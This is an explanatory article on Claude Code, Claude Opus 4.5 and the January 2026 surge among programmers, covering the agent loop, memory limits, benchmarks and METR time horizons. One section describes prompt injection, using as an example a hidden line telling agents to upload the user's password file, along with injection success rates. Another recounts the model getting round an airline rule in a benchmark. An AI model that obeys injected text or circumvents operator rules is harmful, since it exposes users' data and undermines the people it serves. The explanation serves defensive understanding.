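# Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.5: the surge among programmers in January 2026

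## What Claude Code is and how it works

Many programmers spent the late December 2025 holidays using Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, with Anthropic's newest model, Claude Opus 4.5. By mid-January 2026 the enthusiasm had spread to executives, investors and people who had never written a program. Olson (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Claude Is Taking the AI World by Storm* that coders had gone on a "Claude bender" over the break, and that newcomers were posting about the first software they had made. Others had used the tool on health data, expense reports and a corrupted hard drive full of wedding photos. Claude Code was ten months old by then, and its first users had been much less impressed.

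Claude Code and Opus 4.5 together make a coding agent, a system that reads files, edits code, runs commands and repeats until a programming task is done. Opus 4.5 is a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text, including program code, one token at a time. A token is often part of a word, and AI companies charge by the token. A language model on its own can only produce text, so it cannot open a file or start a program. Claude Code is what engineers call a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and a kind of memory.

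The same harness can run different models, so a change in what users experience may come from either the harness or the model. The harness improved throughout 2025, while Opus 4.5 arrived only in November. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on software writer Martin Fowler's website, attributes the turning point to the combination of the two.

Claude Code began in the terminal, a text window where users type commands to a computer. A programmer can start almost any program from a terminal, and so can an agent with access to one.

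### From prototype to product

Anthropic had been working towards a tool like Claude Code since its founding. The fullest account is the company's own history, "The Making of Claude Code", published on 7 July 2026 and retold at length by the Chinese technology publication 字母榜 in *亲历者讲述：Claude Code是怎样炼成的？* (2026). Dawn Drain, who joined in 2021, spent most of her first three years trying to build a model that could program at least as well as she could. She and her colleagues started with single small functions, most of which failed their tests. In 2022 the company built its first attempt at a product, a coding assistant that plugged into the code editor VS Code. Users could chat with it and get a few alternative suggestions, but it could not look through a project by itself or run anything.

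The researchers then connected the model to a command line that stayed open inside an isolated environment, so it could run code and see the output. They added search tools in 2023. Rewriting a whole file to change one line is slow and risks breaking things, so Drain taught Claude to write a diff, the standard notation that marks which lines to delete (in red) and which to add (in green). She later joked that this took her an embarrassingly long time.

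This work produced an internal command-line tool, clide, which was slow and needed a string of obscure commands to start. Even so, Drain used it to answer questions about folders far too big for the model to take in, by splitting the job among a hundred copies of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model, and collecting the answers. Boris Cherny, an engineer new to the company, had just written a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program, submitted for review before merging) by hand when his colleague Adam Wolff told him he should have used clide. Cherny pasted in the description of the problem, and clide produced the entire pull request, something he had never seen a tool do. The change was five to ten lines long.

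Cherny joined Anthropic's experimental product group, Labs, in September 2024. He had not yet used Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs send text to the model, so he wrote a small chat program to learn it. He recalled in Y Combinator's *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny* that he put it in the terminal to avoid building a user interface. Then he let the model use tools, mostly to see whether they were any good. The demo, called Claude CLI, took about two days to make. When asked what music was playing, it took a screenshot of Apple Music and read the title from the image. According to 字母榜, Cherny's post about the demo on the company's Slack drew two or three likes. The next day at the office, he saw a colleague, Robert Boyce, using it to write code.

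Claude Code was only partly a side project, though reporters have generally called it one, as Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) does. Labs had assigned Cherny to coding tools, and Ben Mann, the co-founder who set up the group, had talked him out of a more modest code checker. But nobody had asked for a program in a terminal. "There was no master plan," Cherny said in Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a 2025 podcast interview with him and the product manager Cat Wu.

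About 20% of Anthropic's engineers used Claude Code on the first day and 50% by the fifth, according to The Pixel Pioneers' *How Claude Code is built* (2025), a copy of an article by the technology writer Gergely Orosz. Cherny told Bloomberg that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, asked him whether he was forcing people to use it. Anthropic debated whether to release the tool or keep it as an advantage for its own staff. The project was approved in December 2024, and six or seven people built much of what was still missing, including the login, in a two-week sprint.

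Anthropic released Claude Code on 24 February 2025, and the programmer Simon Willison noted it on his blog the same day (*Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, 2025). A widely read Fortune article from the height of the excitement, *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026), wrongly dates the release to February 2024, seven months before Cherny started on the prototype.

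Anthropic introduced Claude Code as a "limited research preview" in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, which gave more prominence to the new model. The company wrote that the tool was already indispensable to its own team and that, in early testing, it had finished in one pass tasks that would take a person 45 minutes or more. The people who built it remember a rougher tool. Wu recalled that early testers liked the idea but ran into a lot of bugs, and Cherny told Y Combinator that in February 2025 it wrote perhaps 10% of his code. Both accounts can be true, since a tool may do a few long tasks very well and still be useless for most of the day's work, but the 10% figure is the better guide to what an ordinary user would have found.

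The low figure was part of the plan, because Cherny's rule was to build for the model that would exist six months later. Mann similarly advised building something that works two or three times in ten, since the next model may raise that to eight. Claude Code left beta in May 2025, the month of the Claude 4 models, and gained connections to code editors and to GitHub, the site where most programmers store and review their projects. In the Latent Space interview, Cherny estimated that Claude had by then written about 80% of Claude Code's own code, though Wu added that people reviewed a lot of it. In the second half of the year, Claude Code began handling longer tasks and gained better ways of undoing mistakes. In a post on 27 December 2025, which Willison (2025) copied to his blog, Cherny wrote that a year earlier Claude had struggled to write terminal commands correctly and had worked for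 "seconds or minutes at a time".

### The agent loop

A session begins when the user types a goal in ordinary language. Claude Code passes it to the model along with a list of tools for tasks such as reading and editing files, searching the project, and running commands. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the model replies with either a request to use tools or a final answer. If it requests tools, Claude Code runs them and adds the output to the text the model was given. The model reads the longer text and replies again, and the cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool request.

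For example, a small online shop might take 10% off any order of $100 or more. A programmer has written a test, a few lines of code that check that an order of exactly $100 is priced at $90. The test fails, and the programmer asks Claude Code to fix it.

The model first requests a test run. The harness runs the tests and returns the error message, "expected 90, got 100." The message includes the name of the discount function, so the model requests a search of the project for that name and gets back a file and a line number. It then requests the contents of the file. The code there applies the discount when the total is greater than 100, but under the shop's rule it should apply when the total is greater than or equal to 100. The model requests an edit that changes one symbol. Depending on the settings, the harness either makes the change or first shows it to the programmer for approval. The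 model then requests another test run. If all the tests pass, it writes a sentence or two about what was wrong, and the loop ends. If the edit has broken another test, the harness adds the new error message to the text and the loop continues.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the same six steps for the instruction "fix the failing tests". The model chooses each step based on the last result rather than following a sequence programmed into the harness. The same loop can therefore answer a question about the code, which takes some reading and no edits, or reorganise a whole program, which takes dozens of steps and a lot of retesting. The user can interrupt at any point by pressing Escape or by typing a correction, which the model will see before its next step.

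The loop is weakest at its end, because it stops when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes what Claude hands back as "something it believes works". In the shop example, the test doesn't depend on the model's opinion, but it checks only one price. If the discount is also wrong for orders in a foreign currency and no test covers that, the agent will report success, and the shop will learn of the error only when customers report it. Much of the skill in using a coding agent is giving it good ways to check its own work.

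### Autocomplete, chat and vibe coding

Programmers had used AI for years before Claude Code, mostly as autocomplete. GitHub's Copilot, which launched in June 2021, suggests the next few lines as the programmer types. The programmer still decides which file to open and what to do in it, and accepts or rejects each suggestion. Anthropic contrasts Claude Code, which can search a whole project and make matching changes in several places, with assistants that see only the current file. This contrast is fair to older assistants but less fair to the AI code editors of 2025, such as Cursor, which did a lot of their own searching for relevant code.

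Someone who programs with a chatbot describes the problem, copies the answer into a file, runs it, copies the error message back into the chat, and repeats. The agent follows the same cycle, but the harness does the copying and running, so each cycle takes seconds and the person doesn't have to be present.

Latent Space credits an earlier program, Aider, as the first successful agent to work this way in a terminal. Claude Code's main rival in January 2026 was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI had earlier used that name for the 2021 model behind Copilot, then dropped the model in 2023 and brought the name back for the agent in May 2025. Cherny said Claude Code stood out for how little it put between the user and the model. He compared it to a Unix utility, one of the small text-based programs that system administrators chain together. Claude Code also cost more than Cursor. In 2025 its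 average active user spent about $6 a day, while Cursor cost $20 a month, and some engineers inside Anthropic had spent more than $1,000 in a day.

Much of the cost of using Claude Code comes from the way the agent works in a loop, because the model has to process the accumulated text again at each step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the launch model, cost $3 per million input tokens, so a step with 100,000 tokens of accumulated text cost 30 cents before any discount for repeated text. A task may need dozens of steps.

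People often confuse vibe coding with the tools that made it practical, such as Claude Code. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, coined the term in February 2025 for making software by describing it in ordinary language, while reading little or none of the code. People use the term loosely. Scientific American's *Software is becoming something you speak into existence* applies it to any writing of code in natural language and calls Claude Code a tool for it, while Fortune (2026) distinguishes Claude Code from "traditional vibe coding with a chatbot" because the agent carries out tasks by itself. The narrower meaning is more useful. It covers someone who runs whatever Claude Code or a chatbot produces and checks only whether the website works, but not a professional who has Claude Code write a change and then reads the diff line by line.

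### Working with a limited memory

Most of the features that users discussed in January 2026 exist because a language model can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time. This limit is called the context window, and the model has no other memory of the work it is doing. Scientific American compares the window to desk space. Claude's window grew from 9,000 to 100,000 tokens in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted up to 200,000, according to *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That is roughly 150,000 words, the length of a long novel. Even that can run short when an agent is working, because the window has to hold every file the agent opens, the output of every command, the whole conversation and the standing instructions.

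When an ordinary chatbot's context window fills up, it can drop the oldest messages, and in casual conversation hardly anyone notices. A coding agent will struggle if it forgets the first half of a program while reading the second half. Claude Code handles this through compaction, in which it summarises the session into notes, empties the window, and continues from the notes. In his newsletter One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos the important facts on his body. Mollick says compaction is the reason the tool can run for hours.

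Cherny's team tried cleverer methods, such as shortening old messages or rewriting the records of old tool use, but settled on simply asking Claude to summarise the conversation. Summaries leave things out, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a session may be lost. For example, a user who starts a session by telling the agent never to touch the payments folder cannot count on it to follow that rule hours later.

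CLAUDE.md addresses that problem, and the related one that each new session starts with an empty context window. It is a plain text file of standing instructions, kept with the project, which Claude Code reads when it starts. A typical file might explain how to run the tests, which code style the team prefers and which folders are off limits. Cherny told Latent Space that the team had considered elaborate designs for memory before settling on "a file that has some stuff". Users can read, correct and share an ordinary file with colleagues more easily than they could a hidden database.

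Everything in the file takes up room in the context window in every session, whether or not the task needs it. Instructions for formatting spreadsheets, for example, would take up room even while the agent repairs a website. A skill is a folder of instructions and tools that the agent loads only when a task calls for it. At the start of a session, the model receives a short description of each skill, and it loads the full text when it selects one, so the user doesn't have to supply the right instructions at the right moment. Anthropic introduced skills on 16 October 2025. Barry Zhang, an Anthropic engineer quoted in Willison (2025), traced them to a prototype he had built to show that Claude Code was a general-purpose agent that needed only a command line and a file system. People at Anthropic therefore saw uses for the tool well beyond programming long before the public did over the holidays.

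Subagents save space in another way. A subagent is a second copy of a model that the main agent starts for one part of a task, with its own context window. To find where in a large program the prices come from, the main agent can send a subagent to read sixty files and report back in a paragraph. The files fill the subagent's window and never enter the main one. This is the principle clide had used with its hundred Haikus. Subagents can also work at the same time, and the main agent can give the easy jobs to a cheaper and faster model. Subagents have the same weakness as compaction, because the main agent receives only what the report includes.

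### Access, permissions and prompt injection

On its own, a model has no access to a company's customer database or to this morning's messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), another product of Anthropic's Labs group, is a standard way to connect AI agents to outside programs and data. A payment company or a scientific publisher writes one connector, which any agent that supports the standard can use. Descriptions of what each connector can do also take up context, so later versions of Claude Code load only the tools' names until the agent needs a tool.

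Many websites offer no connector. The agent can use these through Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets it operate a web browser, scrolling and clicking as a person would. The extension also helps with programming. An agent that has built a web page can read its own code repeatedly and still miss that a button covers the text, but with the browser it can open the page and see how it looks.

This access makes mistakes more damaging. The agent can run any command that its user could, including ones that delete files, and models do make mistakes. Claude Code's older defence is the permission prompt. In the manual setting, the agent has to ask before it edits a file or runs a command. A stricter plan setting lets the agent only read the code and propose what it would do. But prompts bring back the waiting that the agent was supposed to remove. Wu said that many users came to trust the tool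 and wanted it to edit and test unattended, so the team added a setting that accepts edits automatically. By late 2026 Anthropic's documentation also listed an automatic mode, in which a separate program screens most actions and blocks the risky ones.

The second defence is the checkpoint. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before changing it, and the user can go back by pressing Escape twice. Checkpoints cover only files, so they cannot undo an email the agent has sent or restore a record it has deleted from a database on another machine. In One Useful Thing, Mollick advised making backups, keeping the agent to a dedicated folder, and giving it nothing that one cannot bear to lose.

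Neither defence fully addresses prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent follows them. It works because the model receives the user's request and the web pages it opens as text in the same context window, and has no reliable way to tell an instruction from content that looks like one. Suppose someone asks Claude Code to compare three software libraries, and one library's web page contains a line, in white letters on a white background, telling AI agents to upload the user's password file to a certain address. If Claude Code followed that line, it could use the terminal to upload the file, whereas a chatbot without a terminal could do little more than print something odd.

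Anthropic knew of the danger from the start. Its launch announcement in February 2025 mentioned training Claude to resist such attacks, and when the team added a tool for fetching web pages, it limited the tool to addresses that the user had supplied or that appeared on pages already fetched. But each new source of text gives attackers another way to attack. One reader of Mollick's newsletter reported hijacking a skill by hiding a sentence in it, and advised people to install only skills they trusted completely, however legitimate they looked. In a January 2026 announcement that Nolan quotes, Anthropic described securing Claude's real-world actions as "still an active area of development in the industry".

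## Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025: what the new model changed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, nine months after Claude Code. The company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, called it the best model in the world for coding, agents and computer use (operating ordinary programs by clicking and typing). Anthropic's testers reported that it could handle vague requests, fix bugs that ran through several systems, and do tasks that had been nearly impossible for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model released in September.

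Anthropic also cut the price of Opus by two thirds, from $15 to $5 per million input tokens and from $75 to $25 per million output tokens. Reading 100,000 tokens of accumulated text in an agent step now cost 50 cents instead of $1.50, or 5 cents if Anthropic had stored the text from the previous step. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, called the price "a big relief", though OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ($1.25 and $10) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro ($2 and $12) still cost less.

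Before the release, few people had a good reason to pay for Opus. Opus 4.1 cost more than Sonnet 4.5 but scored lower on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from ten benchmarks. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, gives the scores as 59 for Opus 4.1, 63 for Sonnet 4.5 and 70 for Opus 4.5.

For programmers on a subscription, usage limits mattered more than token prices. Anthropic removed the separate caps on Opus and gave subscribers to Max, its plan for heavy users, about as many Opus tokens as they had previously received for Sonnet, so they could now use the company's best model all day. Claude Code changed on the same day. Its plan mode now asked questions first and wrote the plan to a file the user could edit, and a desktop version could run several sessions side by side. Anyone who noticed an improvement that week was therefore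 using a new model in a slightly different version of Claude Code, and probably using the model more.

### What the benchmarks measured

Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a record according to Neowin's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.5*. Each task in this benchmark comes from a real problem reported on GitHub. The model gets the project's code as it stood at the time and has to write a change that fixes the problem. Tests that the model has not seen then check whether the change works. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.5 beat Sonnet 4.5 by 4.3 percentage points. That cut failures by a little under a fifth, which is a decent gain but hardly seems large enough to set off a surge among programmers.

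Claude Opus 4.5 has an effort setting that controls how much it reasons and writes to reach an answer. Anthropic reported that at medium effort it matched Sonnet 4.5's best score with 76% fewer output tokens. Even at Opus's higher price per token, that output would cost about 40% as much as Sonnet's. Artificial Analysis used about half as many tokens to run its index on Opus 4.5 as on GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro, but the Opus run cost more, at $1,498 against $859 and $1,201. Opus 4.5 tied with GPT-5.1 on that index and came three points behind Gemini 3 Pro. It led with 44% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks that is the benchmark closest to what Claude Code does.

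Anthropic also gave the model the two-hour take-home exam it sets for applicants to its performance engineering team, and reported that the model scored higher than any human candidate had. The model ran several attempts in parallel, which no applicant can do. Anthropic noted that the exam does not test collaboration, communication or the instincts that people develop over years.

A benchmark can score an answer as wrong even when users would value it. In one τ2-bench task, the model plays an airline agent whose customer wants to change a basic economy booking. The airline forbids such changes, so the expected answer is a refusal. Opus 4.5 noticed that the rules allowed any passenger to change cabin, and that passengers in the better cabin could change their flights. It proposed upgrading the customer first and then changing the flights, which the benchmark marked as wrong. Anthropic presented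 this as creative problem solving, but admitted that in other settings a clever way around a rule would be the kind of behaviour it tries to prevent.

Opus 4.5 also resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's tests, a single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, against 7.3% for Sonnet 4.5. The success rate against Opus 4.5 rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Willison concluded that developers should still design their programs assuming that a determined attacker will get through.

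### METR's time horizon

The most quoted independent measurement came from METR, a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do without human help. On 19 December 2025, METR added Opus 4.5 to its running list, now published as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model's "50% time horizon" was about 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning it should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. This was the longest time horizon METR had published.

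Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks against the clock, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate. The AI agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results, which in METR (2026) amounts to

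p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve for Opus 4.5 was unusually flat. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. The 50% and 80% horizons determine the whole curve, which gives Opus 4.5 about a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task and 43% on an eight-hour one.

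All these numbers are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, largely because so few of the about 170 tasks were long. In January METR (2026) published a list of the measure's limitations, in which one of its main authors admitted having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

METR revised its figures twice in the following months. At the end of January it moved to a larger set of about 230 tasks, which put Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes. On 3 March it removed an extra term that had mistakenly made every fitted curve a little too flat, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. Both changes are small compared with the original interval. Better results can even lower the estimate. When METR altered the results of a later model, Opus 4.6, so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated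 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the better results on easy tasks made the curve steeper and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

The measure is therefore too imprecise for comparing one model with the next. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the second model came out 15 months later and was obviously better. METR would largely agree. It stands by the long trend, in which horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, but tells readers not to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last.

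The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do. The people METR timed had about as much context as a new hire, so an engineer who knows the project would often be faster than they were. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. A 50% horizon of nearly five hours therefore did not mean that a programmer could hand over an afternoon's work without checking it. METR noted that some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

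### A small improvement across a threshold

Willison offered the best-known explanation of how a gain of a few benchmark points could feel like a major change. On 4 January 2026, Willison (2026) wrote that the latest models had improved in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", suddenly making many much harder coding problems solvable. At the end of the year, in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) recalled that before Opus 4.5 he had not used Claude Code every day, because he had to correct it so often that it did not clearly save him time, but that Opus 4.5 generally got things right the first time.

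The line he describes depends partly on the user. Using a tool that needs constant correction takes as long as doing the work by hand, but the tool saves hours once it needs only occasional correction. At some point between the two, a modest gain in quality changes whether people use it at all.

Long tasks can magnify such a gain. In a hypothetical 50-step task where each step succeeds or fails independently and a single wrong step ruins the result, the chance of success is the success rate per step raised to the 50th power.

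| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.5% | 78% |

A test of single steps would show a rise of one and a half percentage points from the top row to the bottom, but the user would see a tool that mostly fails become one that mostly works. Improvements of this size are plausible. One early customer quoted by Anthropic said that errors in tool use and in building the software had fallen by 50% to 75%. Halving a 2% error rate gives the second row of the table, and cutting it by three quarters gives the third.

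But the mathematical model leaves out an agent's main advantage, which is that it can notice and fix its mistakes. If an agent errs on 2% of steps and catches half of its errors in time, only the uncorrected half count, and its chance of finishing is 61%, the same as for an agent that errs half as often and never catches anything. A better AI model may therefore cross the threshold without making fewer mistakes, if it catches more of them. Kwa and colleagues credited the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

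One mistake can also make later ones more likely, so the simple multiplication is too optimistic. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which earlier errors raised the error rate of later steps in models that answered without reasoning first. When one model, Qwen3, reasoned first, its accuracy stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth turn. Asking a model to reconsider can backfire, because it sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. A failing test is a much better prompt for correction than a general request to check again.

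The assumption of one fixed error rate fits the data worst. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines a continuous version of this assumption, in which the chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. If that held for Opus 4.5, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. Opus 4.5 failed more short tasks and passed more long ones than the half-life model predicts.

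One likely reason is that failures cluster in particular tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. If a model's odds of success depended only on how long a task takes people, and each run were independent, all of a model's runs at a given task should have agreed about 60% of the time, but they agreed 83% of the time. METR found a similar pattern for GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So when an agent fails a long task, the cause is often something in the task that it cannot do rather than bad luck at one step, and in that case running it again will not help. A better model makes some of those tasks possible. That is a different kind of improvement from the one in the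 table, though a user may find the two hard to tell apart.

METR's figures support only part of the argument that Opus 4.5 crossed a threshold. The 50% horizon more than doubled from about two hours for Sonnet 4.5, but the 80% horizon rose only from 21 minutes to 27. The model could complete longer tasks but was barely more reliable on short ones, which counts against an explanation based on reliability. This evidence isn't decisive, because METR's author describes the 80% figure as something of an afterthought, and METR later found that fitting other reasonable curves can as much as double it for recent models.

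Willison had early access to Opus 4.5 the weekend before its release and used it in Claude Code to rework sqlite-utils, a database tool he maintains. In two days, the model did most of the work on 20 sets of changes across 39 files. When his preview expired on Sunday evening with a few jobs still to do, he switched back to Sonnet 4.5 and, he reported the next day, "kept on working at the same pace". He could not name a task that Opus 4.5 could do but Sonnet 4.5 could not.

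His later verdict doesn't necessarily contradict this. A threshold matters only for tasks near it, and Sonnet may have been easily capable of the work that remained that Sunday. By January he also had a month of daily use behind him, and a difference in how often one has to step in is hard to notice in a weekend. Still, he did the most to popularise the idea of a threshold, yet he did not notice when he crossed it, and his clearest description of it came a year later.

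### Model, harness or both

Some of the credit may belong to Claude Code. In January Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked why anyone would use it instead of Cursor, an AI code editor that could run the same model, with the same access and as many parallel agents, inside a proper programming environment. A user called Henry suggested that Anthropic now trained its models specifically for Claude Code. He meant reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. If the model attempted those tasks inside Claude Code, it would adapt to Claude Code's tools and instructions, and might work less well elsewhere.

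The best direct test found no such advantage. In February METR (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex with the harnesses it normally uses, one of which, ReAct, is little more than the basic agent loop. Opus 4.5 did not have a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in METR's own harnesses, nor did GPT-5 in Codex. METR had seen a similar result in November with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's harness and less than an hour in Codex. METR suspected that Codex suited a different way of working from the one METR's tasks require. The same caution applies to all these comparisons, since METR's agents work unattended and most people who praised Claude Code were using it interactively.

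Results on HAL, a public leaderboard for AI agents, point the other way. Opus 4.5 did much better there in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, the leaderboard's own harness, which led the researchers to doubt their assumption that one harness could serve many models. This fits Henry's suggestion, but the researchers also suggested that detailed instructions which helped weaker models had begun to hinder a stronger one. That could explain the gap even if Opus 4.5 was not trained for Claude Code.

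The best supported explanation for the improvement is the model itself. METR measured a sharp rise in time horizon from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 using its usual harnesses, which are unrelated to Claude Code. Companies that ran the model in other products also reported gains. In testimonials published by Anthropic, Cursor reported a "notable improvement" over earlier Claude models, and the makers of the coding agent Junie found that Opus 4.5 beat Sonnet 4.5 on all their benchmarks in fewer steps. Because Anthropic chose the testimonials, they don't indicate the size of the gain, but they do show that it was not confined to Claude Code. Claude Code let the model work with a person's files and tests, as it had done for weaker models since February. It is reasonable to guess that Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 on Claude Code, but nobody outside the company has been able to check.

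OpenAI's models improved in the same weeks, which also suggests that the models were responsible for the change. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Gemini 3 both came out within the week before Opus 4.5. METR's interval for the OpenAI model, from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, overlaps heavily with the one for Opus 4.5. Willison wrote that the GPT-5.1 models had a similar effect on Codex, which became reliably useful for many of his coding tasks.

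OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, not in November alongside Opus 4.5, as Willison wrote in his 4 January post and *November Inflection* repeats. In his later account, Willison instead names the GPT-5.1 models, which did come out in November. Programmers experimenting over the holidays could choose between all of these models, but most of the excitement was about Claude Code.

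## The holiday break: what programmers reported

Most of the talk about Opus 4.5 began a month after its release, but some people noticed a difference sooner. *How I use AI coding tools (in winter 2025)* (2025) describes how one programmer tried Codex at work for a few months, found it slow, and went back to Claude Code with the new model in November. The programmer called the change "night and day". By 26 December, they did almost everything at work in Claude Code and had finished things in half a day that would once have seemed like a week's work or more. They still wrote most of the code for personal projects by hand.

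Over the next three weeks, accounts like this one spread from blogs and X to podcasts and then to the Wall Street Journal. In almost all of them, one person describes their own work, and hardly anyone measured anything.

### Three weeks of posts

On 26 December Andrej Karpathy, who had coined the term vibe coding ten months earlier, wrote on X that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He listed sixteen things a programmer now had to understand, including subagents, permissions, skills and MCP, and compared them to a powerful alien tool that had come without a manual. He guessed that he could be ten times more powerful if he put them together properly, but his point was that he was not achieving this. The post drew attention partly because of who wrote it. *When AI writes almost all code, what happens to software engineering?* (Orosz, 2026) reports that Karpathy had described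 AI coding tools as overhyped as recently as October.

Around the same time, he tried Claude Code on his house. It found the lighting controllers on his home network, looked up the manual, told him which button to press to pair with them, and switched his kitchen lights on and off.

Boris Cherny replied to Karpathy with his own figures. In a 27 December post that Willison (2025) copied to his blog, Cherny reported 259 pull requests in thirty days, containing 497 commits (saved sets of changes) that added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000. He said Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had written every line, compared with perhaps a tenth in February.

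That is nearly nine pull requests a day, weekends included, each adding about 150 lines on average and removing almost as many. Cherny gave no figure for an earlier month, so the count shows who wrote the code but not how much faster he had become. Nobody outside Anthropic could check it, because the company kept Claude Code's source code private. Orosz raised this objection and noted that a tool's creator has an obvious reason to show it off. He believed the claim anyway, because he had talked to Cherny and had himself stopped writing code by hand.

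The posts multiplied after New Year. David Holz, founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, wrote that he had done more personal coding projects over Christmas than in the previous ten years. He added that he could "sense the limitations" but that nothing was going to be the same. He didn't name a tool. The post drew over a million views, and Elon Musk replied that we had entered the singularity, the hypothetical point at which technology begins to advance beyond human control. On 2 January the entrepreneur Alex Lieberman proposed a community for Claude Code users, and more than 7,000 people signed up. Both stories come from The AI Daily Brief's *Why Everyone Is Obsessed With Claude Code* (2026), a podcast episode released a week later and devoted entirely to the subject, although there was no particular news to report.

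Orosz wrote in an essay of 6 January that for months he had put off some features for his own business, including group subscriptions for larger companies. Over the break he had Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 write them, reviewed the output, made sure the tests passed, and released a few hundred lines of code to paying customers. He then did the same from his phone while travelling. He called this low-risk work because automated tests covered all the business rules.

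The best-known productivity claims came last, in the Wall Street Journal on 17 January. Malte Ubl, the chief technology officer of the web-hosting company Vercel, told the newspaper that he had finished a complex project in a week that would have taken him about a year without AI. He had spent ten hours a day of his vacation building software, and compared the rush after each run to playing a slot machine. Andrew Duca, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency tax service Awaken Tax, thought Claude Code made him five times more productive. He had planned to hire more engineers but decided not to.

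These estimates differ widely. If Ubl's week was seven ten-hour days, 70 hours replaced a working year of perhaps 1,800 hours, a roughly 25-fold gain. The blogger's half-day in place of a week is a tenfold gain. Both describe a single piece of work that went well, while Duca was describing his work as a whole, where meetings, customers and decisions take as long as before. A 25-fold gain on some tasks would make a person five times as productive overall only if those tasks had taken up five sixths of the working time.

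Nobody had done Ubl's project without AI, so the year is an estimate too. Duca's cancelled hiring is better evidence that he believed in the fivefold gain than a post on X would be, because his company would be short of engineers if he were wrong. But he could hardly have confirmed the gain after a few weeks.

Many of the same people were uneasy. "I spent my whole life developing this skill," said Duca, who had been coding since middle school. The technologist Ben Werdmuller, whom Willison (2026) quoted on 2 January, expected a split between people who care about the outcome and would be delighted to reach it sooner, and people who find meaning in the engineering and would resent losing it. Willison recalled in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* that he and the hosts of a podcast that month coined the name "Deep Blue" for the listlessness of engineers who feel that AI can do anything. TechNews' *Midjourney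 創辦人一問，掀開科技圈「AI 疲勞」共同心聲* (2026) quotes Holz as writing in July that his friends with the newest coding tools all felt extremely productive and extremely drained.

### Jaana Dogan's post

On 3 January, Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google responsible for the Gemini API, wrote on X: "I'm not joking and this isn't funny." She said her team had been trying since the previous year to build distributed agent orchestrators, systems that coordinate many AI agents. There were various options, and not everyone agreed. She gave Claude Code a description of the problem, she wrote, and in an hour it generated what the team had built the year before. PPC Land's *Google engineer's Claude Code confession rattles engineering teams* (2026) reports that the post had 5.4 million views within hours.

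She gave more details when people questioned her. The description was three paragraphs long and contained nothing specific to Google, because she could not share company information. Google allowed Claude Code only for open-source projects, so she had tried it on what Willison quoted her as calling "a toy version on top of some of the existing ideas". The result was not perfect, and she was still working on it.

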